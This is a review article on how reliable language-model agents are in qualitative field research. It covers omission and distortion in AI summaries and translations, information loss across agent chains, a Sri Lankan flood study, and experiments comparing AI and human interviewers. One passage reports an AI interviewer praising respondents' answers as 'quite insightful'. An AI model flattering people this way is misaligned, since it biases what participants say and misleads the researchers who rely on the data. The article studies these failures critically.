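# Reliability and human oversight of language-model agents in field research

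## What language-model agents do in fieldwork and where errors enter

In field research, researchers in social science, public health and development collect material directly from people and places. These field data can be interviews, survey answers, workshop notes or photographed documents. In the last few years, researchers have begun to give parts of this work to language-model agents. An agent here is a language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT) set up to carry out a task over several steps, choosing each action based on what it has received so far. An AI interviewer is an agent that asks a person questions by text or voice and chooses follow-up questions based on the answers. Other agents translate, label or summarize the answers.

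How far people can rely on an agent's output depends largely on its fidelity, the degree to which a transcript, translation or summary matches its source record, without additions, omissions or changes of meaning. The source record is the recording, transcript or original document that the agent worked from. Human oversight mostly consists of validation loops, steps in which people compare an agent's output with the source record or with their own knowledge, and their corrections change the output. Reading a summary and merely finding it plausible is not a validation loop, nor is raising objections that leave the summary unchanged.

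### From the question to the report

An interview study starts with a guide that lists the main questions every participant should get and the topics worth pursuing. In a semi-structured interview, the interviewer keeps to the guide but improvises follow-up questions, called probes. Someone then transcribes the recording, and someone translates it if the researchers do not read the language. Next, a researcher codes the text by giving each passage a label, or code, such as "cost of water" or "distrust of officials". A summary condenses one interview, while a synthesis combines what many people said into common findings. The report presents those findings to readers who have not met the participants.

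An agent can do some of the work at each of these points. For the interview, *AInterviewer* (Gårdhus, Vitsakis and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source platform that splits the interviewer's job among several agents. Classification agents make yes-or-no judgments about whether the participant has already answered the next question, refused the current one, or had enough follow-ups. A reformulating agent rewords main questions to fit what the participant has said, if the researchers allow it, and a probing agent writes the follow-ups. Researchers can instead have the platform ask the main questions word for word, so that answers stay comparable, and let the model write only the follow-ups.

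Agents also work on the text after the interview. In *AI Conversational Interviewing*, Wuttke, Lang and colleagues (2026) ran AI interviews about migration in Germany, by voice or chat, and collected 571 complete cases. A language model then split the transcripts into 16,034 short units and gave each a provisional topic and type of argument. Trained researchers checked these labels against a codebook. In a flood study in Sri Lanka, agents took part from the interview through to the workshop summary.

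A fixed questionnaire puts the same words and answer options to everyone, and a supervisor can read it before fieldwork starts. An AI interviewer composes some of its questions during the conversation, which can reveal differences that a fixed scale would hide. In an exploratory analysis by Wuttke and colleagues, supporters of two German parties, the SPD and the FDP, stood fairly close together on an 11-point immigration scale (5.2 and about 6.5), but social cohesion took up 19% of the SPD supporters' remarks and only 9% of the FDP supporters'. However, nobody can read the improvised questions in advance, and they depend on the model as much as on the interview guide. When the team tried its tested instructions on the newly released GPT-5, the interviewer lost focus and asked so many follow-ups that the interviews ran far too long, so the team stayed with an older model.

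A transcription tool is supposed to turn everything said in a recording into text, so anyone with the recording can mark its mistakes. An agent that writes a summary has to leave out most of the text, and whether it left out the right parts is a matter of judgement, so errors at this stage are hard even to count.

### Kinds of error

Researchers who study human interpreters already have a vocabulary for part of this. *The Effect of Language Barrier and Non-professional Interpreters*, on conversations between Azeri and Persian speakers in an emergency department, has three categories: omission, addition and mistranslation. All three carry over to agents, if mistranslation is widened to any change of meaning, but interviews need a few more. Take an invented case. A woman in a hill village is talking about the new water pump:

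"The pump works, I think. My sister-in-law says the water makes the children ill. I haven't seen that myself. In the dry months we still walk to the river."

| Kind of error | What happens to her answer |
|---|---|
| Addition | A monthly fee for the pump appears in the summary. She never mentioned one. |
| Omission | The walk to the river in the dry months disappears. |
| Changed meaning | "We still walk to the river" becomes "we no longer walk to the river". |
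| Lost hedging | "The pump works, I think" becomes "the pump works". |
| Lost disagreement | The whole family appears content with the water. |
| Wrong attribution | The woman herself appears as the one who blames the water for the illness. |
| Leading question | The interviewer had asked: "How has the pump made your life easier?" |
| Shallow question | After the remark about ill children, the interviewer moves on to the next topic. |

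The kinds of error overlap. *Google Translate Voice App vs. Qualified Interpreters* (Feinberg, Lee-Laminack and colleagues, 2026) reports a medical case in which a doctor's "every morning even if you don't have a headache" was translated as "If you don't have a headache every morning." Losing the word "even" helped turn the instruction into something close to its opposite.

### What a reader of the summary cannot see

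Omissions are harder to find than additions. A reader who wonders about the monthly fee can look for it in the transcript, but someone who reads that the pump works has no reason to look for a river. To find the omission, a checker must go through the source record and check whether the summary includes what each passage says. That takes about as long as reading the interview, which is the work the summary was supposed to save.

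Readers' impressions are a poor guide to how much information survives when agents pass text to one another. In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) passed texts through chains of 100 language-model calls, with each call instructed to share the important parts with the next agent. People who read the final texts rated them as more credible and polished than the originals, but remembered fewer facts and saw less balance between viewpoints. Having the model write up the final text of a news story for a human reader barely changed the average number of surviving details, which went from 8.7 to 8.8 out of an original 26.

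Later checks on an agent's work are limited to the records a team keeps. In *AI-Conducted Interviews in Empirical Software Engineering* (Gheyi, Albuquerque and colleagues, 2026), participants talked to a customised ChatGPT interviewer on their own accounts and then submitted the summary it wrote. The researchers did not systematically collect the conversations. They could establish that 61 of 66 submissions had the expected format, that one contained no usable interview content, and that two were about a different topic from the one on the form. But nobody can now establish what the well-formed summaries left out or altered, and the researchers state that they did not assess fidelity. Participants could look at the summary before submitting it, but the researchers rightly decline to treat this as confirmation. One participant reported that the interviewer had mistaken a cough for an answer,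 an error that would look like any other answer in a summary.

Wuttke and colleagues kept speaker-labelled transcripts of their voice interviews but no audio. This protects respondents, but no one can check the transcripts for misheard words against what was said.

Bad questions are worse than bad summaries because good records can't fix them. A team can redo a translation from the recording or the coding from the transcript, but if the interviewer never asked which children fell ill, the records won't contain the answer. Researchers can sometimes return to the village, but they will be conducting a new interview with someone who has already been through the first. Of the 66 people Gheyi and colleagues surveyed after their AI interviews, 19 selected generic questions as a weakness, 19 selected limited sensitivity to their answers, and 18 selected insufficient depth.

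Models can also write good follow-up questions. In *Harnessing the Power of AI in Qualitative Research* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 17 people each led an interview while a co-interviewer asked questions that GPT-4o had written. The lead interviewers did not learn where the questions came from until afterwards. Most found the questions relevant, and several thought the questions caught points they themselves had missed. But one, who wanted to find gaps in smart-home products, felt that a question about emotional value pulled the conversation away from her subject. She could decide whether to follow that detour, but when an AI interviewer works alone, no researcher is there to make that decision.

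### When one agent's output is the next agent's input

In some designs, agents depend on one another's output. An early example is *Can Large Language Models Serve as Data Analysts?* (Rasheed, Waseem and colleagues, 2024), which describes six agents for thematic analysis, the search for recurring patterns in a text. The first, the "Analyzer", summarises the text, removes what it classes as unnecessary and passes the rest to a "Coder", whose codes go to further agents that form categories. If the Analyzer leaves out an interviewee's complaint, the later agents cannot code it or include it in a category or theme.

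Some arithmetic gives a feel for the scale of this. Suppose an interview passes through four steps, say transcription, translation, summary and synthesis, and each preserves a given detail with probability 0.95, independently of the others. The detail then survives all four with probability

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.95⁴ ≈ 0.81.

If each step preserves 95% of the details it receives, 1,000 details fall to about 950 after the first step, 903 after the second, 857 after the third and 815 after the fourth. That rate is respectable for a single step, but nearly a fifth of the details are lost over all four. Keeping 95% to the end would require each step to preserve about 98.7%.

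The weak assumption behind the 81% figure is that errors at different steps are independent. The second factor should be the chance that a detail survives translation given that it survived transcription, and each later factor should likewise depend on the steps before it. With a 5% error rate at each of the four steps, 95% of details survive if every step loses the same 50 in 1,000, and 80% survive if each step loses a different 50. The 81% figure is therefore close to the bottom of the range, and errors that overlap raise the average. A higher average is little help if the 50 lost details are all hedges, because the surviving 95% then contains none of the original doubt. Error that falls more often on some groups or answers than on others is systematic, and interviewing more people does not cancel it.

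Ghafouri and Ferrara found a similar pattern in their experiment. After a hundred steps, 34% of the details survived, and most of the loss came within the first 20 steps. A constant, independent loss of 5% per step would have left less than 1%. The name of the town survived in every chain, while claims and hedged phrases had a half-life of a single step. Of the three views set out in a text on data privacy, an average of 0.91 remained. Ten versions of a passage on artificial sweeteners, from very tentative to absurdly certain, all drifted towards the same moderate tone, so confidence rose in the tentative versions and fell in the certain ones.

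Fieldwork needs far fewer than a hundred steps, and telling agents to "share the important parts" encourages them to leave things out. In *Faithful, Not Corrective*, Zeng (2026) sent briefs of twelve invented facts through six agents, each told to pass on the complete message. A strong model preserved at least 97.3% of the facts in every message format, with most of the loss at the first rewriting. A much smaller model preserved between 61% and 82%. Earlier experiments found greater losses, which Zeng attributes to the difference between copying and transforming information. That seems right, and most steps in fieldwork transform information. Neither experiment measured how much information survives from interviews, so the 95% above is only an illustration.

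Mistakes that enter a chain tend to stay in it. Zeng replaced one person's name with a wrong one halfway through the small model's chains, and the wrong name survived the remaining three steps in 83% to 100% of cases, depending on the format. Nothing else in the message could have exposed the error. Similarly, if a summary wrongly says that the village woman blamed the water for the illness, the sentence is plausible, and a reader could catch the mistake only by checking the transcript.

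The obvious remedy is to keep going back to the source record, which has some experimental support. In *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026), agents played small text games with hidden rules and passed what they had learned to the next player in a 300-character note. When each writer saw only the previous note and one new round, much of the learning was lost. When writers could read the full record of earlier rounds, notes of the same length recovered 70% to 82% of that loss in the games where it was largest. Telling writers to record their evidence or keep a structured ledger changed little. The study used games rather than interviews, but the change is easy to copy in fieldwork by giving both the coding agent and the summarising agent the transcript, so that neither works from the other's digest. Human checkers need the transcript too, because they can't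 find what the summaries left out by comparing a synthesis only with those summaries, whether they check all of them or a sample.

### How often people err

People doing the same work as agents make the same kinds of mistakes, so an agent's error rate means little without a human rate to compare it with.

Interpreters are the best-documented case. Feinberg and colleagues gave 14 recorded passages of doctors' speech to qualified medical interpreters in six languages, and other translators put the results back into English. Of the 84 interpreted passages, 17 (20.2%) contained a linguistic error and four (4.8%) contained an error that a clinician considered medically meaningful. For Google Translate's voice mode, both figures were 33.3%. The interpreters' results varied widely by language, from no errors in the Spanish and Arabic passages to errors in nine of the 14 Amharic ones, though some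 of these may come from the back-translation. Training matters a good deal. In a 2012 study of 57 paediatric emergency visits, summarised in *Professional Interpreter Services and the Impact on Hospital Care Outcomes*, 12% of professional interpreters' errors were clinically significant, compared with 22% of those made by untrained stand-ins. Among professionals with more than 100 hours of training, the share was 2%.

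Note-takers lose material as well. *Accuracy of investigators' verbatim notes of their forensic interviews*, by Lamb, Orbach and colleagues, compared supposedly verbatim notes of 20 interviews with children against the audiotapes. The notes lacked 25% of the relevant details and 57% of what the interviewers had said. Only 44% of the details appeared under the right type of question, and readers need to know the question to tell a volunteered answer from a prompted one. But in *Conducting in-depth interviews with and without voice recorders*, experienced interviewers who wrote up their notes straight after the conversation captured detail comparable to that of recorded transcripts, though they grouped it by topic.

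Some interviewers make things up. Schwanhäuser, Sakshaug and Kosyakova (2022), in *How to Catch a Falsifier*, examined a survey of refugees in Germany in which three of 98 interviewers had fabricated interviews. These three submitted 351 of the 4,816 person interviews, or 7.3%. One submitted 289, all fabricated, and the other two fabricated only some of theirs, so between 6.0% and 7.3% of all the interviews were fabricated.

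Agents need to do more than match these rates. The survey organisation could find its falsifiers partly because statistical detection compares interviewers with one another and looks for outliers. That comparison is impossible in a study with a single AI interviewer. A careless human also spoils only some of the interviews, whereas a leading question in an agent's instructions can reach every participant, and the data will still look consistent.

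### Why researchers use agents

Qualitative interviews require skilled people during the conversation and for many hours afterward. *Are verbatim transcripts necessary in applied qualitative research*, which covers two community trials in Ghana, reports that transcribing one hour of interview can take 6 to 10 hours. At that rate, transcribing a thousand ten-minute interviews would take about 1,000 to 1,700 hours before coding began.

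Lower costs make larger studies possible. *Can AI interview?* (2026) traces the ambition to combine the reach of a survey with the detail of a conversation back to the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld, who saw the difficulty of doing so in 1944. Until recently, a team that wanted several hundred people to explain themselves in their own words had to make do with an open text box at the end of a form.

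Agents could also help researchers work across languages, but this has been little tested so far. Beltoft, Schneider-Kamp and Askegaard (2025), in *Interview Bot*, hope that agents will extend qualitative research across geographical, cultural and language boundaries, although they found that their own chatbot sometimes did worse than a human interviewer. In the study by Gheyi and colleagues, participants could choose their language, but 65 of the 66 submissions were in Portuguese, and some people had to ask more than once before the interviewer switched languages.

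Scheduling is the most mundane reason, and perhaps the most persuasive for researchers who struggle to book an hour with software developers. The same participants opened a link on their own devices when it suited them and talked for 10 to 15 minutes, with no researcher present. The researchers did not measure whether this saved them time, and they advise others to inspect every submission before analysing it.

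## A flood study in Sri Lanka: agents from interview to workshop summary

The Nilwala River in southern Sri Lanka floods repeatedly and does great damage. Researchers from the University of Tokyo and three other universities went there to work on the region's flood warning system. *Enhancing Participatory Development Research in South Asia through LLM Agents System* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the agents they used at every stage, from the first draft of a question to the translated summary. A less detailed preprint, *Collaborative Participatory Research with LLM Agents in South Asia* (Zhao, Sriwarnasinghe and colleagues), came out in November 2024.

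The team's method is participatory development research, in which the people a project affects help to choose the questions and interpret the answers. Such work depends heavily on interpreters, and everyday Sinhala is hard for translation software to handle because speakers mix English into it (code-mixing). For example, "bus eka", meaning "the bus", is an English noun followed by a Sinhala marker. Little annotated Sinhala text exists for training a model, so the team used active learning, in which the model selects the examples most worth labelling, and data augmentation, which creates new training examples from existing ones.

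### Four types of agent

The research-design agents write survey questions, interview guides and workshop outlines. Researchers steer them with prompts. One sample prompt begins "Generate three culturally relevant survey questions about water usage practices" and includes an instruction to use mixed Sinhala-English phrases in each. After the fieldwork, the same agents help look for themes.

The translation agents should also preserve idioms, metaphors and the honorifics that Sinhala speakers use to show respect. When they meet an unfamiliar mixed phrase, they infer its meaning from a few worked examples in the prompt. They also use a "cultural knowledge graph", which stores local concepts and the relations between them, and update it as they work.

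Observation agents process sound and images as well as words. Like an ethnographer, they are meant to detect a long pause, a change of pitch or a restless posture and attach a note about it to what the person said.

The engagement agents look after relations with the community. They suggest how to open a workshop, explain consent forms in a mix of languages and log what the other agents change. They also alert the researchers when questions come close to a sensitive subject, such as religious traditions or the roles of men and women.

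### One workshop, from draft to summary

Zhao and colleagues use an illustrative workshop on flood risk to explain how the parts of the design fit together. The team also held actual workshops in the basin.

Before the workshop, the design agents write several candidate questions. One might be "When did you last receive a flood warning, and who sent it?" The agents test the questions on synthetic answers that resemble what residents are likely to say. The translation agents check that each question keeps its meaning across the two languages and does not push people towards an answer, while the observation agents practise on made-up pauses and gestures. The agents revise the drafts until they meet the researchers' thresholds for clarity, accuracy and cultural fit.

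Made-up answers contain only what their maker thought of. If residents mostly hear about rising water from a cousin upstream, but the synthetic answers all mention sirens and text messages, a question about official warnings will pass the test even though it misses the residents' main source. In *'Simulacrum of Stories'*, Kapania, Agnew and colleagues (2024) object more broadly to using models in place of research participants. They argue that qualitative researchers see an interview as something two people build together in a particular setting, so there are no existing answers for a model to imitate. This objection is weaker when the model is used for a rehearsal, provided the researchers then put the questions to real people and can still change them.

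At the workshop, participants are to map the places that flood. The engagement agents might suggest starting with local flood folklore or memories of past floods before turning to the map. While people talk, the observation agents watch for signs of trust or discomfort, and the translation agents translate and summarise the discussion. If someone hesitates over a question, the observation agents flag it, the design agents request simpler wording, and the translation agents supply it. This can happen several times in one conversation, and Zhao and colleagues compare it to how a skilled facilitator works.

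Skilled facilitators can misjudge a pause too. A woman who goes quiet when asked who failed to send the warning may have understood the question and be wondering which officials are in the room. If an agent takes her silence for confusion, it will ask an easier question instead, and her answer to the harder one will never be recorded. The design partly remedies this because every agent tags its output and the engagement agents log each change of wording. A researcher who finds an oddly bland answer can then look up which question the person was asked. Any team could copy that log without the rest of the system.

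After the workshop, the design and observation agents sort the material by topic and propose recurring themes. Researchers and local experts then review these.

### Correcting a misread story

The reviewers' objections go back into the agents' prompts. Zhao and colleagues give a possible example, in which the agents link a traditional story to risk aversion when it is really about historical resilience. They do not include the story, but it could be an old man's memory that whenever the river rose, his grandparents carried the rice up to the rafters and waited. An agent might classify this as fear of floods, while a local reviewer would know that people tell such stories with pride. The mistake matters for a warning system because planners who think residents are fearful will expect them to leave when the siren sounds, but these residents may well stay home.

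The plan is less clear about how the reviewer's correction then changes the theme. Feedback is supposed to lead to new prompt templates, and the agents also adjust their "semantic weighting and cultural context embeddings". A researcher can rewrite a prompt in a minute and undo the change just as fast, but changing how a model produces embeddings, the lists of numbers it uses to represent meaning, usually takes further training. Zhao and colleagues do not explain how a reviewer's remark would change the embeddings.

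A new prompt can also introduce errors. An instruction to treat stories of past floods as signs of resilience would correct the interpretation of the old man's story but misinterpret that of a neighbour who really is afraid. Somebody has to run the earlier transcripts again under the new prompt and check what else has changed, a step the published workflow doesn't include.

A more serious weakness is that the reviewers see only themes. If two of thirty participants say that nobody can hear the siren on their side of the river, and no agent makes a theme of it, the reviewers never learn of the problem. In the position paper *Beyond One User and One Model*, Wang and Kuang (2026) warn that language models can push a research team to agree too early and can erase marginalised voices. They propose that teams should be able to trace findings to individual quotes, control which steps they delegate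 to a model, and have a structured way to bring out conflicting interpretations. An attached quote would have let the reviewer read the old man's own words, and a record of the disagreement would have kept both interpretations open until the team resolved it. But attaching quotes to themes would not reveal the siren problem, because no theme covers it. To find it, a reviewer would need a list of the passages that no theme uses.

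It also matters who the local experts are. Photographs from the fieldwork show interviews at the Disaster Management Centre, at a local government office with the Hydrology Department, and at the Irrigation Department. Officials know the river well, but they are poor judges of complaints about officials. *Validation of the early action protocol for flood disasters* (Alahacoon, Amarasinghe and colleagues, 2025) describes a more conventional exercise in the same basin, a workshop where government agencies, technical institutions and humanitarian groups refined flood plans that communities had developed. A resident could compare the revised plans with the originals. In the agents' workflow, agents have already turned what residents said into themes before it reaches the reviewers.

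### What the fieldwork shows

Most of the paper describes what the agents should do. Its account of what they did in the Nilwala basin is short and credits "the agents" as a group, so the table lists each report under the type of agent whose job it matches.

| Type of agent, with the team's name for it | Job in the design | Reported from the field |
|---|---|---|
| Research design (Participatory Research Design and Analytics Agents) | Draft and revise questions, look for themes | Helped write culturally appropriate questions and find communication bottlenecks between agencies |
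| Translation (Socio-Semantic Mediation Agents) | Translate mixed speech, preserve idioms | 35% improvement on specialist terms, and one worked example |
| Observation (Ethnographic Intelligence Agents) | Read tone and gesture | No example or result |
| Engagement (Community Engagement Orchestration Agents) | Explain consent, keep the log, raise alerts | Helped design workshop activities, with no extract from the log |

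Zhao and colleagues do not state how many people took part. They also give no error rate for the summaries, no count of reviewers' corrections and no comparison with human interpreters, so it is unclear how many misreadings, if any, the validation loop caught.

The one performance figure, which also appears in the preprint, is the 35% improvement in translation accuracy for specialist terms over "standard multilingual models". Zhao and colleagues do not name those models, describe the test set or define accuracy, and this leaves the number nearly empty. If the standard models got 40% of the terms right, a 35% relative improvement brings that to

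0.40 × 1.35 = 0.54,

so nearly half the terms are still wrong. Starting from 70%, the same improvement gives 94.5%. If the team meant percentage points, 40% becomes 75%. The size of the test matters as well. Getting 27 of 40 terms right where the old system got 20 is a 35% improvement, and so is getting 270 of 400 right where it got 200, but seven extra terms could easily be luck.

The 35% figure would cover only vocabulary even if it were well documented. A translator can get "sluice gate" and "catchment" right and still drop an "even" or a "not" that is essential to the sentence's meaning. It is also unclear which system produced the figure. Zhao and colleagues attribute it to a hybrid of statistical and neural translation, but the labels on their worked example refer to multimodal language models, which read images as well as text.

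The main substantive finding is that outdated communication methods and bureaucratic procedures hindered effective disaster management. This is probably true, but a language model could write much the same sentence about flood warnings in many countries without having seen a single interview. A quote from an interviewee about a particular warning that arrived late, and where it was held up, would show that the finding came from the Nilwala basin. Without such a quote, a reader cannot tell whether the agents found this in the field data, the model produced it from its training, or the researchers heard it themselves.

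### A contact list in two languages

The worked example is the only agent output that a reader can inspect closely. It is a contact list, apparently for a local council, with nine divisions or posts, nine addresses and nine telephone numbers, although the caption describes it as real-time summary and translation during a participatory workshop. A model turned the handwriting into Sinhala text, which was then translated into English. The figure labels both results as accurate.

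In the machine-readable text of the published PDF, eight of the nine telephone numbers are the same in Sinhala and English. The ninth, a landline, has seven digits after the area code in Sinhala but six in English. A PDF's machine-readable text can omit characters that are visible on the page, so the missing digit is worth checking against the printed figure before citing it.

The addresses look stranger, because seven of the nine lines in the English text name the same office at the Galle bus terminal. The landlines on the list have the area code of Matara, the city at the mouth of the Nilwala, and Galle has a different one. Someone from the area might notice the mismatch at once, but a reader in Tokyo or Copenhagen would have no reason to.

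The two faults need different checks. Comparing the English with the Sinhala is enough to find the missing digit, but it would not reveal a problem with the Galle address, because the Sinhala already repeats it down the list. Someone would have to check the handwritten sheet to see whether its writer entered the same office repeatedly or the model wrote the line twice and then kept repeating it, as language models sometimes do.

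Unlike a smudged photocopy, a language model's output looks equally clean whether the model read a digit, guessed it or skipped it. The English list has headings, tidy bullet points and correct spelling, and someone who knows no Sinhala has little else to judge it by. There are a few signs of error, such as an "Ancient Officer" who works in the "Ancient Division", but a busy reader could take these for local job titles. Few people would notice that the telephone number is one digit short until they tried to call it during a flood and could not get through.

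Numbers are among the easiest parts of a translation to protect, because a few lines of ordinary code can compare the digits in two texts, or copy them across so that the model never has to write them. There is no similar shortcut for idioms or expressions of doubt.

One list cannot show how often such faults occur, and the models that produced it date from 2024 or earlier. The list also contains no opinions, so it cannot show how well the agents summarise a discussion. A test would need many sheets and a correct reading of each to compare against. *Generative AI for Analyzing Participatory Rural Appraisal Data* (Sheshadri, Radhakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) partly does this by comparing how three models interpreted hand-drawn workshop material from several Indian states, with writing in more than one language.

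### Oversight, and what came later

Zhao and colleagues conclude that "Human Oversight Remains Indispensable". They report that the agents made the work more efficient and added depth, while researchers supervised the process, interpreted cultural context and made the ethical judgements. They also want community members to keep contesting what the models produce. The contact list supports both points, perhaps more strongly than they intended.

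This conclusion is in tension with Zhao and colleagues' case for saving money. They hope that teams will spend less on language mediation and more on engaging with communities and validating results. But to validate a translation from Sinhala, a team needs someone fluent in both languages, the kind of person whose time the agents are meant to save. The team still saves money if checking is faster than interpreting, or if checking part of the material is enough. Zhao and colleagues don't report the hours needed for either task.

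The ACL Anthology, the archive that holds the 2025 paper, contains no later field study that fills these gaps. As of December 2026, So Morikawa's author page there lists only that paper. Members of the group have published measured tests of other systems. In *AGENTiGraph*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025) used 3,500 queries from an educational setting to test a chatbot that builds and searches structured knowledge. The chatbot classified 95% of the queries correctly and successfully executed 90%. The Sri Lankan study has no comparable result with a stated number of cases.

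Five of the Sri Lankan study's authors also worked on a paper about floods in China. In *Multi-Stage Simulation of Residents’ Disaster Risk Perception and Decision-Making Behavior*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) used agents to play residents. They gave 300 agents the same mix of ages, incomes and education as about 1,500 survey respondents in Zhengzhou, a city that flooded catastrophically in 2021. They then asked the agents the survey's questions. The agents' average scores were within 0.13 points of the human averages on a scale from 1 to 5.

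This comparison does use human data, but comparing averages is a lenient test. A town where half the residents answer 1 and the other half 5 has the same average as a town where everyone answers 3, but it needs a very different warning campaign. The team then had 6,400 agents choose between four ways of preparing for a flood, but had no choices by real residents for comparison.

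## AI and human interviewers compared in experiments

Zhao and colleagues did not compare their agents in the Nilwala basin with human interpreters, so their fieldwork cannot show whether people would have done better. The evidence is stronger for interviewing, because a few researchers have randomly assigned participants to a human or an AI interviewer, which makes it less likely that one group had more talkative people. The main example is *Can AI interview?*, published in October 2026, in which a Copenhagen team analysed interviews with 41 university students.

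### Forty-one chat interviews

The interviews asked students about a time when they had received help with their studies, then about a time when they had needed help but not asked for it. Each half had six open questions with suggested follow-ups. The AI interviewed 20 students. The other 21 were each interviewed by one of two people who had some training in qualitative interviewing but were not experts. Everyone typed in the same chat interface, with the human interviewers in an adjacent room, and the students knew whether their interviewer was a person or a machine.

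The AI interviewer ran on OpenHermes 2.5, an open model with about 7 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The model is very small by current standards, but using it let the team keep every transcript on its own server.

Two coders then rated a random sample of 395 answers for specificity (how concretely an answer describes particular experiences) and relevance (how well it addresses the question). The coders did not know who had asked the questions, though the style may sometimes have revealed this.

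| Measure | AI interviewer | Human interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered per interview | 31 | 14 |
| Respondent's text per interview | 3,244 characters | 1,968 characters |
| Length of one answer | 112 characters | 150 characters |
| Time to produce the next question | 3 seconds | 39 seconds |
| Specificity (1 to 5) | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| Relevance (1 to 5) | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| People who skipped a question | 5 of 20 | 0 of 21 |

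The differences in the number of questions and the total text were statistically significant. Those in answer length, specificity and relevance were not.

### Where the extra text came from

The AI interviewer collected 65% more text in about the same time, with a median interview of 28.9 minutes against 28.3. It would be easy to conclude that it was better at getting people to talk, but the waiting times suggest a duller explanation. At 39 seconds for each of 14 questions, students with a human interviewer spent about nine minutes waiting. Students with the AI interviewer waited for about a minute and a half. Subtracting this from the mean interview lengths (26.7 and 30.3 minutes) leaves about 17.6 and 28.8 minutes for reading and typing. The text per minute of that time is then

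human interviewer: 1,968 / 17.6 ≈ 112 characters

AI interviewer: 3,244 / 28.8 ≈ 113 characters.

This calculation is rough because it combines averages, but the students seem to have written at the same rate with both interviewers. The AI interviewer just left them more time to write. Human interviewers do not usually need 39 seconds to think of the next question in a spoken interview, so most of this advantage would probably disappear.

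The guide allowed at most 44 questions, and seven of the 20 AI-led interviews reached that limit. With a higher limit, the AI interviewer would presumably have asked even more.

More text isn't necessarily better data, as the Copenhagen team acknowledges. A student might explain why she didn't ask her supervisor for help by writing, "He sighed last time I asked." A researcher could build a whole theme on those 28 characters. Another student might write four times as much about the importance of independent learning without revealing anything about what happened. Repetition also raises character counts, since someone who answers the same question in three slightly different ways produces three answers' worth of text.

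### What 41 people can and cannot show

The experiment found no significant difference in specificity, but it was too imprecise to show that the two interviewers were equally good. The team's interval for the difference runs from 0.71 points in favour of the human interviewers to 0.36 in favour of the AI. On the coders' scale, 3 stands for "some detailed information" and 4 for "substantial detailed information", so the human interviewers could have been ahead by most of the difference between those two levels. The interval for relevance is much narrower, from 0.11 in favour of the human interviewers to 0.05 in favour of the AI. The two were close on this measure, but nearly every answer got the top score, so it could separate only on-topic answers from off-topic ones.

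A standard formula gives an idea of how many people a firmer answer would take. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference *d* at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

*n* = 2 × (2.8 × *s* / *d*)²

people, where *s* is the standard deviation of the scores. In this experiment *s* was about 0.55. With 20 people in each group, *d* comes out at about half a point. To detect the 0.2 points that separated the two averages, each group would need about 120 people, and more if the researchers corrected for testing several outcomes at once.

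On the first day, the AI interviewer malfunctioned, repeating questions and in one case producing long passages unrelated to the interview. The team discarded all four of that day's AI-led interviews and revised the system, but kept the four human-led ones. Those four had an average specificity of 3.21, against 3.88 for the later human-led interviews. Without the first day, the possible human advantage grows to 0.94 points. The team reports all this openly, and it is reasonable to repair a broken system before testing it. For planning fieldwork, though, it matters that four of the first 24 AI-led interviews were unusable.

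The skipped questions are the clearest mark against the AI interviewer. Students in both groups had a skip button, but only five people used it, 22 times in total, and all five had the AI. If the interviewer made no difference, the chance of all five landing in the AI group would be

20/41 × 19/40 × 18/39 × 17/38 × 16/37 ≈ 0.021,

or about one in 48. The team suggests that refusing a machine may feel less awkward, that the students may have treated the interview more like a survey, or that the constant follow-ups became repetitive.

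A larger study lends some support to the last of these. In *InterviewPlayground* (Ivey, Liang and colleagues, 2026), five AI interviewers questioned 450 people about weight management, Asian American identity or the use of AI at work. Among the 40 interviews that participants rated lowest, the most common failure was repetitive questioning, with one participant complaining of hearing the same question for the sixth time.

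These results come from an old and small model. Gårdhus and colleagues, from the same research group, have since been testing a much larger one, gpt-oss-120b, and report that it writes better follow-up questions. The comparison also favored the AI in some respects, because the human interviewers could not build trust through small talk at the start or use their voices or faces. The Copenhagen team expects human interviewers to do better face to face, and advises researchers to use expert ones wherever they can afford them.

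### An earlier comparison

*Can AI interview?* claims to be the first direct comparison of data quality in AI-led and human-led interviews. Wuttke and colleagues had already described their 2025 study as the first detailed comparison of the two. They ran it in an online seminar on survey methods, where students took turns interviewing and being interviewed about politics and democracy. The human interviewers had just heard a ten-minute talk on interviewing, and the AI interviewer used GPT-4 Turbo. The study produced six human-led and five AI-led interviews.

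The Copenhagen study's claim to be the first comparison is fair if it means the first with enough interviews for a useful statistical test and with both interviewers in the same medium. In the seminar study, the human interviewers held spoken conversations, while most people interviewed by the AI typed at least some of their answers. Unlike the larger Copenhagen study, though, the seminar study had two research assistants check every interviewer turn and mark each breach of the interviewing guidelines. They counted an average of 72 breaches per AI-led interview and 64 per human-led one.

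The human and AI interviewers made similar numbers of errors overall, but of different kinds. The human interviewers accounted for 94% of the failures to restate an answer to check that they had understood it, and for 75% of the cases where an interviewer suggested what the respondent might say. The AI interviewer tended to praise people, telling one that their definition of politics was "quite insightful". It also accounted for 88% of the missed follow-ups after a surprising or unclear answer, although it had asked suitable follow-ups in the researchers' own tests beforehand. The AI interviewer in Copenhagen had the opposite problem and often asked as many follow-ups as its guide allowed, so whether an AI interviewer asks the right number seems to depend heavily on its instructions.

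Coders in the seminar study rated answers given to the AI as slightly less specific than those given to human interviewers (3.1 against 3.6). The Copenhagen team, which modelled its specificity scale on this one, found a difference in the same direction. Either difference could be due to chance, but together they make a small advantage for human interviewers more plausible than one for the AI.

According to an LSE summary, sociology PhD students from Harvard and the London School of Economics (LSE) judged interviews by a widely reported LSE chatbot comparable to those of an average human expert. The Copenhagen team points out that the study did not compare AI-led interviews with human-led ones, so the students had to rely on their own idea of what an average expert would achieve. *AI chatbot can conduct research interviews on unprecedented scale* (Times Higher Education, November 2024) nevertheless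 described the result as a strong performance in trials "against human interviewers".

### Clear answers with little personal content

Measures of relevance and specificity can miss what researchers most want from an interview. Cuevas, Scurrell and colleagues (2025), in *Collecting Qualitative Data at Scale with Large Language Models*, tried to measure this with 399 US employees of a large technology company. The employees typed their views on how AI systems should behave, for example regarding fairness or safety. About a third got a chatbot with two fixed follow-ups, which requested elaboration and an example. The rest were split into two groups, and both got follow-ups that GPT-3.5 wrote in response to their answers. One of these groups also saw a summary at the end.

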